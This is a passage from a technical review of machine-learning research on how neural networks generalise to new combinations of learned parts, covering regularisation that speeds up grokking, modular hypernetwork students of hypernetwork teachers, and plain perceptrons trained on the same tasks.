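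The twelvefold gain also depends on the settings used. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the penalty by trial and error and set weight decay to 0.03, at the higher end of what they consider practical. Power and colleagues used a weight decay of 1 in most of their experiments, and stronger weight decay might well have narrowed the gap. The networks without a penalty all generalised eventually, so the penalty mainly affected how soon networks found a general rule.

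The faster networks may also have found a different rule from the slower ones, since *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites earlier findings that networks can compute the same modular operation through more than one internal mechanism.

### Learned regularity or any narrow bottleneck

The fixed autoencoder is a useful control because it still has a bottleneck of two numbers but learns nothing about the student. When it compressed rows, it reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 41,000 for hidden units and 33,000 for attention. The selective autoencoder was faster still, by a factor of 1.3 for hidden units and 2.5 for attention. Most of the gain for hidden units therefore came from imposing some low-dimensional constraint rather than from learning, while for attention the two contributed about equally.

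In the column results, by contrast, a fixed autoencoder hardly helped with hidden units and prevented seven of the eight attention runs from generalising within 150,000 steps, but the selective version on attention was the fastest of all. The benefit here clearly depended on learning. A random autoencoder can reconstruct only an arbitrary family of patterns, and having to imitate them may make the task harder for the student.

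Learning from all the activations was slower than selective learning in every version, and for rows it was also slower than no learning. This fits the concern that an unselective autoencoder adapts to the student's irregular activations and so removes the pressure to change them. But each median comes from eight runs, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tested a simpler, linear constraint that works without training a separate network. For each hidden layer, the method finds a chosen number of perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and penalises variance along all other directions. On division modulo 97, it reduced the average number of steps from 330,900 to 8,400 (39-fold) in a plain network without attention, and from 89,400 to 48,700 (1.84-fold) in a Transformer.

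These results come from the best settings in a search. When Kazanskii varied the number of unpenalised directions in the plain network, the averages on division ranged from 19,500 to 81,100 steps, partly because each failed run counted as 500,000 steps. Even so, the gains show that a large acceleration doesn't require a learned model of regularity, at least in plain networks.

For Transformers, the closest comparison is Sheppard and colleagues' row penalty on hidden units, which gave a gain of about 3.2 times. This comparison suggests some advantage for a learned, nonlinear penalty. But the two studies used different network sizes, amounts of training data and weight decay, so the advantage might disappear in a direct test.

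Low dimensionality doesn't seem to be enough by itself either. In Kazanskii's runs on modular addition without the penalty, the effective dimensionality of the deepest layer halved within about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the networks took roughly 250,000 to 500,000 steps to generalise. With the penalty, both happened earlier and much closer together. The activations probably have to settle into the right few dimensions, and limiting the number of dimensions only makes that easier.

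Kazanskii's experiments also give some evidence about the gradual start. They suggest that delaying the penalty can help, but that the best delay depends on the task. On modular addition, runs took an average of 7,000 steps when the penalty began at step 2,000, compared with 21,900 when it began at step 500 and 25,500 when it began at step 16,000. On division, the starting step made no consistent difference.

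### Cost and scale

The gains are measured in training steps, not computing time, and each step also runs and trains the autoencoder. Compressing columns makes the autoencoder very large, because it needs a separate input and output for every possible input to the student. For division modulo 97, with 9,312 problems and 128 units on either side of the bottleneck, the autoencoder has about 2.4 million weights. The Transformer it regularises has about 400,000, not counting those that represent the symbols. For the butterfly, with 65,536 pixels, the autoencoder has about 17 million weights.

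The column version, as it stands, therefore cannot be used for a student of a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to list. Small training batches also cause difficulty, because each batch covers only some of the problems and the autoencoder receives zeros for the rest.

Compressing rows takes much less compute, because the autoencoder's size depends on the width of a layer and not on the number of inputs. The autoencoder in the row version for attention has fewer than 400 weights, yet this version still reduced the median number of steps from 98,000 to 13,000. It was also more reliable without weight decay, which makes it the better candidate for larger networks.

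However, Sheppard and colleagues tested both versions only on small networks, and their Transformer experiments relied on every problem having the same length and layout. For example, the symbol before the equals sign was always the divisor, so each attention weight had a consistent role. In ordinary text, the word in a given position can play a different role in every sentence, so the method would need to adapt.

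## A modular student of a modular teacher

Sparse wiring and a penalty on irregular units are general priors, which don't specify what kind of parts a teacher has. Schug and colleagues tested a much more specific prior by building the student from the same kind of modules as its teacher. This student also trained on many related tasks that reuse the same modules in different combinations, whereas the networks that copied the skull trained on a single picture. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, a student that performs the training tasks perfectly must have recovered the teacher's modules and can also perform tasks that combine them in any other way.

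### A teacher that adds up modules

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. The teacher here is a simple one that stores M modules, Θ₁ to Θ_M, each of which is a complete set of weights for the first layer of a small network. A list of M numbers, the task code z, determines how much of each module a task uses. The teacher adds up the modules in those amounts:

W(z) = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

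The small network then applies these weights to an input x:

f(x; z) = a · ψ(W(z)x)

Here ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU, and a is a list of output weights that all tasks share. Most tasks use only a few modules, so most numbers in their codes are zero.

The teacher adds the modules before it applies ψ, so its output for a combination need not equal the sum of its outputs for the separate modules. Suppose a hidden unit receives 3 from one module and −2 from another. With ReLU, the unit's activation is 3 for the first module alone, 0 for the second alone and 1 for the two together.

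The student has the same form, with its own modules Θ̂ and output weights â, but it never receives the task code. For each task it gets only inputs and the teacher's outputs, and it has to find a code ẑ of its own that makes its outputs fit. Its error on a task is

L(z, ẑ) = ½ E_x [ (f(x; z) − f̂(x; ẑ))² ]

where E_x is the average over inputs and f̂ is the student's output. Training looks for the modules and output weights that minimise the average error over tasks when each task has its best code:

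min over Θ̂, â of E_z [ min over ẑ of L(z, ẑ) ]

The inner minimisation fits a code to one task while the modules stay fixed. The outer minimisation changes the modules, which affects every task. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a learner uses many tasks to find shared structure that makes new tasks easier to learn.

At test time, the student gets examples of a new task and repeats only the inner step. A "held-out" combination is therefore one that was absent when the student learned its modules, though the student still sees examples of it at test time. If no code makes the stored modules reproduce the new task, extra examples won't help.

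### What perfect training guarantees

Schug and colleagues prove two theorems, both of which assume unlimited data for each task. One concerns generalisation. If the student's training error is zero, its error is also zero on every task that the teacher's modules can form, provided that these conditions hold:

- **Compositional support:** every module appears in at least one training task.
- **Connected support:** the training combinations do not divide into groups that have no module in common.
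- **Full input coverage:** the training inputs come from every region of the input space.
- **Matching dimensions:** the student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, and there are no more modules than inputs.

The theorem also excludes degenerate teachers, such as one with a hidden unit that has zero output weight and so doesn't affect the outputs.

Compositional support is easy to justify because a student can't learn a module that never affects its data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses a similar condition, module coverage, to identify when Transformers will handle new tasks.

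Input coverage matters because ReLU units differ in where they switch on. If two units were on for every training input, their contributions would add up to one linear function, and the student could divide that function between the two units in any way and still fit the data.

The other theorem concerns recovery. A student of matching size has zero error on all tasks exactly when its modules are an invertible linear mixture of the teacher's, apart from the order, sign and scale of the hidden units. The mixing also converts one network's task codes into the other's:

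ẑ = Fz

The matrix F is the same for every task. This is linear identification, and in this setting it is equivalent to generalising to all combinations. So a student that fits its training tasks with the wrong internals will fail on some new combination, unlike the two copying networks in the first section, which had different internals but would give the same outputs on any test.

Linear identification still doesn't recover the individual modules. The student's first module could be the sum of the teacher's modules 1 and 2, and its second could be their difference. The student could then reproduce the teacher's module 1 by weighting each of these by ½, and it would perform every task perfectly. But changing one number in its code would change the weights on both teacher modules at once.

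Separating the modules would require a further prior. Schug and colleagues cite Lachapelle and colleagues (2023), who showed that a penalty on absolute values can separate the underlying factors when tasks are sparse, linear combinations of features. Similarly, an absolute-weight penalty separated x1 from x2 in the copying example.

### Six modules in two groups

Connected support is the least obvious condition. Suppose the teacher has six modules and each training task combines two of them in varying amounts. The training pairs are 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. Every module appears, so the support is compositional, but it is not connected because modules 1 to 3 never appear in the same task as modules 4 to 6.

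Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its outputs, as long as all their weights move with them. Suppose the teacher has two hidden units, both with an output weight of 1. The student could store modules 1 to 3 with the units in the teacher's order and modules 4 to 6 with the units swapped. It would still fit every training task perfectly, because each task uses modules from only one of these two groups.

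The combination 1–6 uses one module from each group, and the student now adds weights that belong to different units. The table gives a possible example for one input, with both modules used in full. Each pair of numbers gives the values for the two hidden units.

| Network | From module 1 | From module 6 | Sum | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2, −1 | 1, −3 | 3, −4 | 3, 0 | 3 |
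| Student | 2, −1 | −3, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Changing the code generally can't fix this, because it changes how much of module 6 the student uses but not the order of the units inside it. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of hidden units. In a teacher with 16 hidden units, the second group could have any of 16! (about 21 trillion) orders relative to the first. All of them fit the training tasks, but only one gives the right output for combinations that include modules from both groups.

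Adding the pair 3–4 to the training tasks removes this freedom. The student can now reach zero training error only if modules 3 and 4 have the same order. The pairs 1–2 and 2–3 already give the first three modules one order, and 4–5 and 5–6 do the same for the last three. All six modules therefore share a single order, and the combination 1–6 works even though modules 1 and 6 never appeared together in training.

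### Why a few tasks cover many combinations

M − 1 pairs can connect M modules, so five pairs are enough for six modules. But each pair has to appear in more than one mixture. If the student trained on only one fixed mixture of each of the five pairs, it could store each mixture whole in one of its six modules and fit the training data without learning anything about the mixtures' parts.

The theorem has a finite version that gives a sufficient number. For a combination of d modules, d + 1 tasks with randomly chosen amounts are almost surely enough, so a pair needs three. The total for a chain of pairs is

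3(M − 1)

With six modules, this comes to 15 tasks, compared with 63 possible combinations of one or more modules. With 20 modules, it comes to 57 tasks, compared with more than a million combinations.

The number of tasks can grow linearly because the student has only M modules to determine. Once it has them in a consistent order, a new combination is another sum that it doesn't need to learn separately. However, this counts only tasks, and the theory assumes unlimited examples for each one.

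Schug and colleagues tested the theory on a teacher with six modules, 16 inputs and 16 hidden units. They trained students until the error fell below 10⁻⁷, then used the two sets of task codes to estimate the mixing matrix F. After accounting for this mixing, they measured how closely each student's hidden units matched the teacher's and scored the student by its worst match. Scores were high when the training combinations were connected and noticeably lower when they were not. The same was true when modules entered each combination in fixed amounts, although the proof relies on amounts that vary continuously.

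### Learning from limited data

For a more realistic test, the researchers built a teacher called a hyperteacher. Its modules generate the weights of several layers, and each task adds up a few modules in fixed amounts. The student infers the task code from 256 examples and tests it on another 256, and the errors on the second set are used to update its modules. In the main experiments, the researchers held out a quarter of the module combinations.

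They compared two modular students. The linear hypernetwork adds up stored modules, as the teacher does. The nonlinear hypernetwork first passes its task code through several layers, so the code relates to the weights in a more complicated way.

They also trained two monolithic learners, which have no stored modules to combine. MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, learns one set of initial weights and adjusts all of them for each task. ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", learns one set of features for all tasks and adjusts only the output layer. The four learners had roughly the same number of parameters.

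The table gives results for a teacher with eight modules. Accuracy is how often the student's largest output was the same as the teacher's, out of eight possible outputs.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | ANIL | MAML | Linear hypernetwork | Nonlinear hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two modules | Training combinations | 60.0% | 61.3% | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| One or two modules | Held-out combinations | 59.8% | 60.6% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
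| One or two modules | Four modules | 59.8% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| One or two modules | Eight modules | 58.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% | 33.1% |
| One module | Training combinations | 66.2% | 65.4% | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| One module | Two modules | 56.9% | 49.2% | 30.6% | 30.5% |

Both hypernetworks lost very little accuracy on held-out combinations. ANIL and MAML also lost very little, but they had learned the training tasks badly. Their low scores with eight modules therefore mostly reflect trouble learning any of these tasks, rather than particular trouble with new combinations. A monolithic learner that had mastered the training tasks would give a clearer test of whether generalisation requires modules.

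With only four teacher modules, the gap between familiar and new combinations was larger. MAML's accuracy fell from 68.4% on familiar combinations to 55.4% on new ones, and ANIL's from 66.5% to 60.8%. The modular students' accuracy also fell, from 88.3% to 76.4% for the linear hypernetwork and from 98.1% to 90.9% for the nonlinear one. Again, the modular students did better largely because they fit the tasks better.

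In single-module training, no two modules appear together in a task, so the student can store each one with its hidden units in a different order. As the theory predicts, both hypernetworks learned the training tasks well but scored only about 30% on pairs of modules, far below ANIL. When the training tasks included some pairs, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 95.9% on held-out ones. The architecture was the same, so the difference must have come from the combinations in the training data.

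The same prior can therefore help or hurt. The hypernetworks also performed worse than ANIL when the researchers left one module out of training entirely and then tested combinations that included it.

#### Reading the task code

To isolate the effect of connected support, Schug and colleagues compared two sets of training tasks for an eight-module teacher. Both sets included each module on its own. The disconnected set added the 12 pairs whose modules come from the same half of the eight, making 20 tasks. The connected set added 16 pairs of nearby modules, including some from different halves, making 24 tasks. The test used the ten pairs in neither set, all of which combine modules from different halves.

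The researchers then trained a linear decoder to predict the teacher's task code from the student's. The decoder was almost perfect on the test combinations when the support was connected, but much worse when it was disconnected, even though training had covered every module. Leaving a module out of training also reduced decoding accuracy, but less than disconnected support did.

Linear decodability is usually weak evidence of recovery, but for the linear hypernetwork it tests the theory's specific prediction that ẑ = Fz. The theory makes no such prediction for the nonlinear hypernetwork. Its code could have been related to the teacher's nonlinearly, but it was also linearly decodable.

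### Preferences and goals in grid worlds

In both tests so far, the teacher was a hypernetwork. Schug and colleagues also used two simulated grid worlds whose tasks had hidden parts but were not generated by a network.

In one, an agent collects coloured objects on a 5 × 5 grid. Eight hidden preference vectors each assign a value to every colour, and each task combines up to three of them to set the agent's rewards. The student gets examples of the best action values, which are the long-run rewards the agent can expect from each possible move. It has to infer the preferences from 16 arrangements of the objects and predict the action values in new ones. The best route depends on which objects are worth a detour, so the action values for a task are not just the sum of those for each preference vector.

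Both hypernetworks had lower errors than ANIL and MAML on new combinations of preferences. Their errors rose when the training combinations formed disconnected clusters, even though the number of combinations was similar. Their errors also rose significantly when one preference vector was missing from training.

The other grid world is an 11 × 11 maze in which an agent must reach an object and perform the right action on it. A goal specifies one of five mazes, one of five objects, one of two actions and one of four quadrants for the object's location, which makes 200 possible goals. The researchers held out a quarter of them. For each goal, the student got one demonstration of the best behaviour and had to predict the best actions after the agent and the objects had moved.

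The hypernetworks again did better than the monolithic learners on new combinations. When the researchers removed every goal in one quadrant from training, the hypernetworks' accuracy fell more than ANIL's and MAML's. We would expect this if the hypernetworks relied on the separate parts of each goal, since they had no chance to learn the missing part.

These experiments suggest that the advantage extends beyond teachers that are hypernetworks. But the grid worlds have no teacher weights to align the student's modules with, so they provide evidence that the student learns useful structure, not that it recovers a teacher's structure exactly.

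### Where recovery breaks down

The condition that the student's dimensions match the teacher's would be hard to meet with an unfamiliar teacher, because nobody would know how many modules or hidden units it had. With extra units, a student can fit all its training tasks without recovering the teacher's structure, even when the tasks have connected support.

Schug and colleagues give an example with one hidden unit and three modules, whose weights are A, B and C. The training pairs are 1–2 and 2–3. A student with three hidden units can store these weights:

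| Student's hidden unit | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Output weight relative to teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | B | C | 1 |
| Third | 0 | B | 0 | −1 |

In a task that uses modules 1 and 2, the second and third units cancel, and the first gives the right answer. In a task that uses modules 2 and 3, the first and third cancel instead. When a task uses all three modules, no two units cancel. If the modules contribute 2, −3 and 2 for some input and the teacher's output weight is 1, the teacher outputs 1, but the student outputs 0 because all three of its units are off.

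In practice, a little extra capacity helped, because gradient descent had trouble reaching a low error without it. But on tasks with fixed amounts, recovery got noticeably worse once the student had more than about eight times the teacher's hidden units or twice its modules. With 16 times as many modules and 16 or 32 times as many hidden units, alignment was between 0.67 and 0.77, where 1 means linear identification. Changing the strength of weight decay made little difference.

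These thresholds apply only in some settings. Extra capacity did no apparent harm when the amounts varied continuously, or in either grid world within the range tested. The hypernetworks that learned from the hyperteacher had four times as many modules and hidden units as it did and still generalised well.

Another failure occurred when tasks combined more modules than in training. A nonlinear hypernetwork trained on one or two modules at a time did much worse with four and fell below ANIL with eight, while the linear hypernetwork's accuracy fell more slowly. A student that fully met the theorem's conditions would have handled all of these tasks.

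Part of the problem seems to be finding the right code, since the student improved somewhat in preliminary experiments when it took more gradient steps at test time. The nonlinear hypernetwork's larger drop might also mean that the layers that process its code had learned to handle only the range of codes that occurred in training.

As the teacher gained modules, the number of training tasks needed for 90% accuracy on held-out combinations grew faster than the linear count in the theory. Accuracy also fell when the student had fewer than 256 examples per task. However, students of teachers with more modules could still generalise when a larger share of the combinations was held out.

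The theorems describe students that have already reached zero error but don't guarantee that gradient descent will produce such students. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) acknowledged the same gap in an earlier theory, though its experiments suggested that training usually finds modular solutions. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), an ordinary modular network did worse than a monolithic one at learning sine waves until the researchers gave it better initial weights.

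In Schug and colleagues' test with four teacher modules, the linear hypernetwork was the less reliable student, even though its form was closest to the teacher's. Its average on held-out combinations was lower than the nonlinear hypernetwork's and had a reported uncertainty of 10.1 points, compared with 0.3 for the nonlinear one.

### How closely the student must resemble its teacher

The nonlinear hypernetwork's success suggests that a student needn't process its task code exactly as the teacher does. But this hypernetwork's last step still adds up stored sets of weights, in amounts that its earlier layers compute from the code. Both students therefore share the teacher's central feature, that a task selects and combines weights, and the experiment doesn't test a student that lacks it.

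Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues came closer to testing this in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (2024). They used the same kind of teacher, again with six modules, and a student that predicts the next output from examples of a task without changing its weights. A standard Transformer fitted the training tasks fairly well but failed on held-out combinations. Yet a linear decoder could recover the task code from the Transformer's activations even for those combinations.

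They then added a hypernetwork that took the Transformer's output as a task code and turned it into the weights of a small network, which made the prediction. This student did generalise to held-out combinations. Disconnecting the training combinations severely reduced its accuracy on new ones but had almost no effect on the standard Transformer, which suggests that only the student with the hypernetwork had learned reusable modules. The task code could be decoded from both students, so they differed in whether the rest of the network could use it.

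The added hypernetwork also made the student less flexible. Kobayashi and colleagues gave both networks a control task whose weights were random and did not come from the teacher's modules. The standard Transformer had modest success, while the one with the hypernetwork failed completely. With a teacher whose structure is unknown, such a failure could at least reveal that the assumed structure was wrong. The absolute-weight penalty in the copying example would not reveal this mistake, because the student would still fit perfectly.

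Building the right division into a student can also help in simpler networks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained networks on a Gaussian function of two inputs, which a network can compute by adding a quadratic function of each input and transforming the sum. A network with separate blocks learned both quadratic functions, up to an added constant and a scale factor, and generalised to inputs outside the training range. A fully connected network and one with a bottleneck did not.

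A less specialised student might still have some of the structure it needs. Kobayashi and colleagues show that a Transformer can in principle imitate the teacher's hypernetwork by using one attention head, a unit that passes information between positions, for each module. The strength of each head's attention would then serve as a number in the task code. Their standard Transformer could therefore have represented the right solution, but it didn't learn to do so during training.

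*Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2024) gives evidence that Transformers sometimes learn such codes. It treats the attention strengths across heads as a task code and reports that this code predicted which operations a network was performing, even on unseen combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that standard networks could also generalise to new combinations with enough data and a large enough model, so a built-in hypernetwork may not be necessary at that scale.

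## Plain networks on the same kind of teacher

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether a student needs built-in modules by keeping the hypernetwork teacher and replacing the modular student with a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary fully connected network with several hidden layers. The perceptron receives the input x and an encoding of the task code as one list of numbers, and learns to predict the teacher's outputs. Unlike the modular student, it doesn't store modules or add up sets of weights.

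The teacher turns 16 inputs into 16 outputs through 16 hidden units. Each task uses up to K of the teacher's M modules, each in an amount from 0.5 to 1.0. In the main comparison, M is 16 and K is 3, which allows 696 combinations of modules. The standard student has four hidden layers of 1,024 units. It has about 3.2 million weights, roughly 700 times as many as the teacher. It gets a continuous supply of new inputs for its training tasks but none for the held-out tasks.

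### More tasks and larger networks

The researchers increased the number of training tasks by adding modules to the teacher, letting each task use more modules, or holding out a smaller share of the tasks. Each change improved the student's predictions on held-out tasks, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output. The number of training tasks a student needed to exceed an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so students needed to train on a smaller share of the tasks when the total was larger.

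Wider and deeper students also did better, given enough training tasks. Schug and colleagues found the opposite for modular students, which recovered the teacher less well when they had many spare modules and hidden units.

Redhardt and colleagues then varied how the student learns which task to perform. They gave it the task code, a fixed rotation of the code, or an instruction in words. They also tried three encodings that scramble the code nonlinearly or leave it out: the output of an invertible neural network, a version that cuts the range of amounts into intervals and shuffles them, and a set of example inputs and outputs. The table gives R² for the student's predictions on held-out tasks, and for linear decoders that predict the task code from the encoding or from the student's third hidden layer.

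| Task encoding | Student's predictions | Code read from the encoding | Code read from the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Rotated code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Invertible network | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Shuffled intervals | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Examples only | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

These scores are too high for a student that copies its answer from the most similar training task. If a held-out task shares two of its three modules with a training task, and all the modules contribute equally, copying a hidden unit's summed input from that training task would give an R² of only about one third.

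The result also held for a teacher with three hidden layers, though those tasks were harder. In the grid world with combined preferences, students reached 92% accuracy on new combinations with the three linear encodings, but only 82% with the invertible network and 84% with the shuffled intervals. The researchers did not test examples in the grid world because the input would have been too large.

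### How a plain network can compute the teacher

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a perceptron with ReLU units can approximate any such teacher to within an error ε, using a number of neurons that grows in proportion to

1/√ε + M

The main difficulty is multiplication. The teacher multiplies amounts in the task code by inputs, whereas a ReLU network can only form weighted sums and cut off negative values. Their proof builds a network that gets around this in three stages:

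1. The first layer computes the weights that the teacher would use for the task. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in the task code, so an ordinary layer can produce it. The layer also passes x along.
2. The next layers multiply each of these weights by the matching input. They use the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and approximate each square with short straight lines, which ReLU units can draw.
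3. The remaining layers add up the products, apply the teacher's ReLU and use its output weights.

Between 0 and 1, n straight segments of equal width can approximate x² to within 1/(4n²). Ten segments give an error of at most 0.0025, and 20 reduce it to about 0.0006, so the number of neurons needed for an error of ε grows only with 1/√ε.

The construction can be smaller than the theorem states. The teacher in the experiments has 16 × 16 = 256 first-layer weights for any one task, however many modules it stores. The hidden layers therefore need not grow with M; only the task code and its outgoing connections do.

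In the construction, the connections from one number in the task code to the first layer carry exactly the weights of one module. A plain student that learned this solution would therefore have recovered the teacher's modules without having a part designed to hold them. Redhardt and colleagues don't report comparing their students' weights with the teacher's modules. Their students generalise to new combinations, but this doesn't establish that they compute the outputs as the teacher does.

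The theorem also doesn't show that training will find this solution, which the researchers leave as an open question. They suggest that gradient descent favours simple solutions, and that memorising becomes more complicated relative to the general solution as the teacher grows. With up to three modules per task, going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of combinations from 696 to 5,488, almost eightfold, while the general solution at most doubles in size. This argument makes their results less surprising but doesn't guarantee them. Kobayashi and colleagues' standard Transformer, for example, had a general solution available and did not learn it.

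### Training tasks that fit several teachers

Schug and colleagues' theorem covers students that are themselves hypernetworks. Redhardt and colleagues extend one of its conditions, connected support, to students of any kind. Their argument needs only two teachers that agree on every training task.

The six-module example from the previous section supplies such a pair. Suppose the student with the swapped hidden units, which fitted every training task, is the teacher. The training data are the same, so they contain no information about which teacher produced them. But for the combination of modules 1 and 6, one teacher outputs 3 on the example input and the other outputs 0. A student trained on these data can give only one answer, and even the midpoint, 1.5, is wrong by 1.5 for either teacher.

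Swapping units works in that example because both have the same output weight. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, each hidden unit affects the 16 outputs in different proportions, so a swap would normally be visible in the training tasks. A wider teacher can still cause the same problem by using separate hidden units for the two groups of modules. If a module from one group contributes 3 to a unit and a module from the other contributes −2, the original teacher adds them before the ReLU and gets 1. The wider teacher applies the ReLU to each separately and gets 3. The two teachers give the same outputs whenever a task uses modules from only one group.

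The argument shows that success can't be guaranteed, but a student could still succeed if its prior happens to favour the right teacher. Nothing in the training data could confirm that the prior does so.

In the experiments, perceptrons did worse on new combinations when the training tasks formed disconnected groups or when one module never appeared. Scores also dropped noticeably when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were especially common. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorise the few tasks in which a rare module appears, so training does little to make it learn how that module combines with others.

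### Why earlier plain learners failed

These results seem to conflict with the earlier failures of ANIL, MAML and the standard Transformer, but the three studies differ in several ways.

| Study | Information about the task | Possible combinations in training and test | Plain learner | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schug and colleagues | 256 examples | 36 (eight modules, up to two per task) | ANIL and MAML | About 60% accuracy |
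| Kobayashi and colleagues | Examples in the Transformer's input | 15 (six modules, two per task) | Two-layer Transformer | Failed |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Task code or another encoding, including examples | 696 (16 modules, up to three per task) | Four-layer perceptron | R² of 0.95 to 1.00 |

Access to the task code probably made learning easier for most of the perceptrons, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the perceptron that got only examples still reached 0.97.

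The choice of learner explains part of Schug and colleagues' result. Their teacher's hidden units switch on at different inputs for each mixture of modules, and ANIL's single set of features can't match all of these patterns. Neither ANIL nor MAML mastered even the training tasks, so their low scores are weak evidence about plain networks that can master those tasks.

The failure of Kobayashi and colleagues' Transformer is more informative because the model fitted its training tasks fairly well. It trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of modules, in continuously varying amounts, and was tested on the other three (1–4, 2–5 and 3–6). Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failure, because the researchers tried up to six layers and several widths and chose the settings that did best on the held-out pairs.

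In the student that succeeded, the task code passed to the added hypernetwork acted as a bottleneck between inferring the task and carrying it out. The researchers tried codes of 6, 8 and 12 numbers. The code with 6 did best, and the teacher also had 6 modules.

Redhardt and colleagues' students most likely managed without such a bottleneck because there were many more combinations. Experiments with other kinds of tasks support this explanation. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations in basic settings, and that more data of the same kind was not enough to fix this. Increasing the number of different concepts helped, even with dataset size held constant.

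*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect in a robot that learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robot always trained on one third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of the new commands when there were 180 possible commands, but on only 29% when there were 48.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), larger models were consistently better at combining familiar relations. *COGITAO* (2025) compared models of one million to 25 million parameters on visual puzzles, using 100,000 training examples, and found that larger models were not noticeably better on new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues found that size helps when there are enough training tasks, so both results could be right.

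#### Later work on inferring and carrying out tasks

A Transformer may not need a hypernetwork to handle new combinations if its input contains the right examples. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), Transformers that were shown examples of the separate parts of an arithmetic task could then perform an unseen combination without any examples of it. From these examples, the Transformers could learn how the task was divided into parts, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues' student had to discover the division on its own.

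Other researchers have also separated inferring a task from performing it. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) uses a probabilistic method to infer which context a recurrent network is in, then selects the network's components accordingly. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that generates a specialist network from a few solved puzzles. Adding a task label improved its performance on the 14 transformations it trained on, but worsened it on ten new combinations of them. A label that only names a familiar task may encourage memorisation, whereas the encodings that Redhardt and colleagues used contain information about the task's parts.

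#### Tasks that apply their parts in sequence

A hypernetwork teacher adds its modules together, so their order doesn't matter and a small change in the task code changes the outputs only slightly. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* tested a harder kind of combination, in which each module transforms the previous module's output. The modules were six random lookup tables that replace each letter with another. Transformers trained only on the final outputs answered every training task correctly but scored 0% on new sequences of modules, even with only two modules per sequence. Those also trained on the intermediate outputs were nearly perfect.

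With more varied modules, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, students that saw only final outputs often appeared to generalise. Much of this success came from test sequences that differed from the training sequences but had the same overall effect. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, but 4% when no test sequence was even weakly equivalent to a training sequence.

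Redhardt and colleagues define a task family in a way that excludes exact equivalents, so this shortcut can't explain their results. But the results may depend on how smoothly the teacher combines its modules. For the lookup tables, students needed the intermediate outputs, which reveal part of the hidden structure that a student normally has to infer.

#### The remaining case for architecture

Redhardt and colleagues accept that architecture affects how much data a student needs. When they gave Transformers the task code directly, the Transformers needed fewer training tasks than the perceptrons to reach an R² of 0.95. Both designs are general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't measure how much data built-in modules would save. In theory, Schug and colleagues' modular student needs at most 45 suitably chosen tasks for 16 modules combined in pairs. Redhardt and colleagues give no comparable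 limit for plain networks.

Built-in modules may also allow a smaller network. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* compared networks that get their weights from a hypernetwork to networks that, like the perceptrons, receive the task code as an extra input. For the same error, the network that processes the input can be much smaller if its weights come from a hypernetwork, not counting the size of the hypernetwork.

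### Reading the task from hidden layers

In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, perceptrons that did better on new combinations also tended to have hidden layers from which a linear decoder could recover the task code more accurately. They trained the decoder on the training tasks and tested it on held-out ones. The pattern held across amounts of training data, network sizes and task encodings. For the three nonlinear encodings, the code was much easier to decode from the hidden layer than from the student's input, so the network had converted it into a more usable form.

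The researchers also prove that if a student is right with probability above 1 − δ, and any two tasks differ on enough inputs, then some decoder can recover the task code with probability at least 1 − √δ. For example, if the student is right more than 99% of the time and any two tasks agree on less than 80% of inputs, some decoder recovers the code at least 90% of the time.

However, the decoder in this theorem is applied to the encoding that the student receives, not to the student's hidden layers, and may be nonlinear. The theorem therefore shows only that the student's input must identify the task. The linear code in the hidden layers is an experimental finding, and a more interesting one, because a network could in principle generalise without it.

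Some perceptrons received the task code directly, with each module's amount in its own input unit, which is about as disentangled as an input can be. Yet in the networks that failed on new combinations, a linear decoder could not recover the code from the deeper layers. A disentangled input is therefore not enough to ensure that a network handles new combinations, because later layers can mix the factors in a way that works only for familiar tasks.

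Keeping the factors readable isn't enough either, since Kobayashi and colleagues' standard Transformer failed on held-out pairs despite having a decodable task code.

#### Image generators

Redhardt and colleagues looked for the same relation in four image generators, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote 27 families of prompts that combine familiar elements, from a purple elephant to a bear with strawberries for eyes wearing a crown. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the elements in each picture, and counted an image as a success only if all of them matched the prompt. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the same elements from the generator's hidden activations, and tested them on combinations left out of training.

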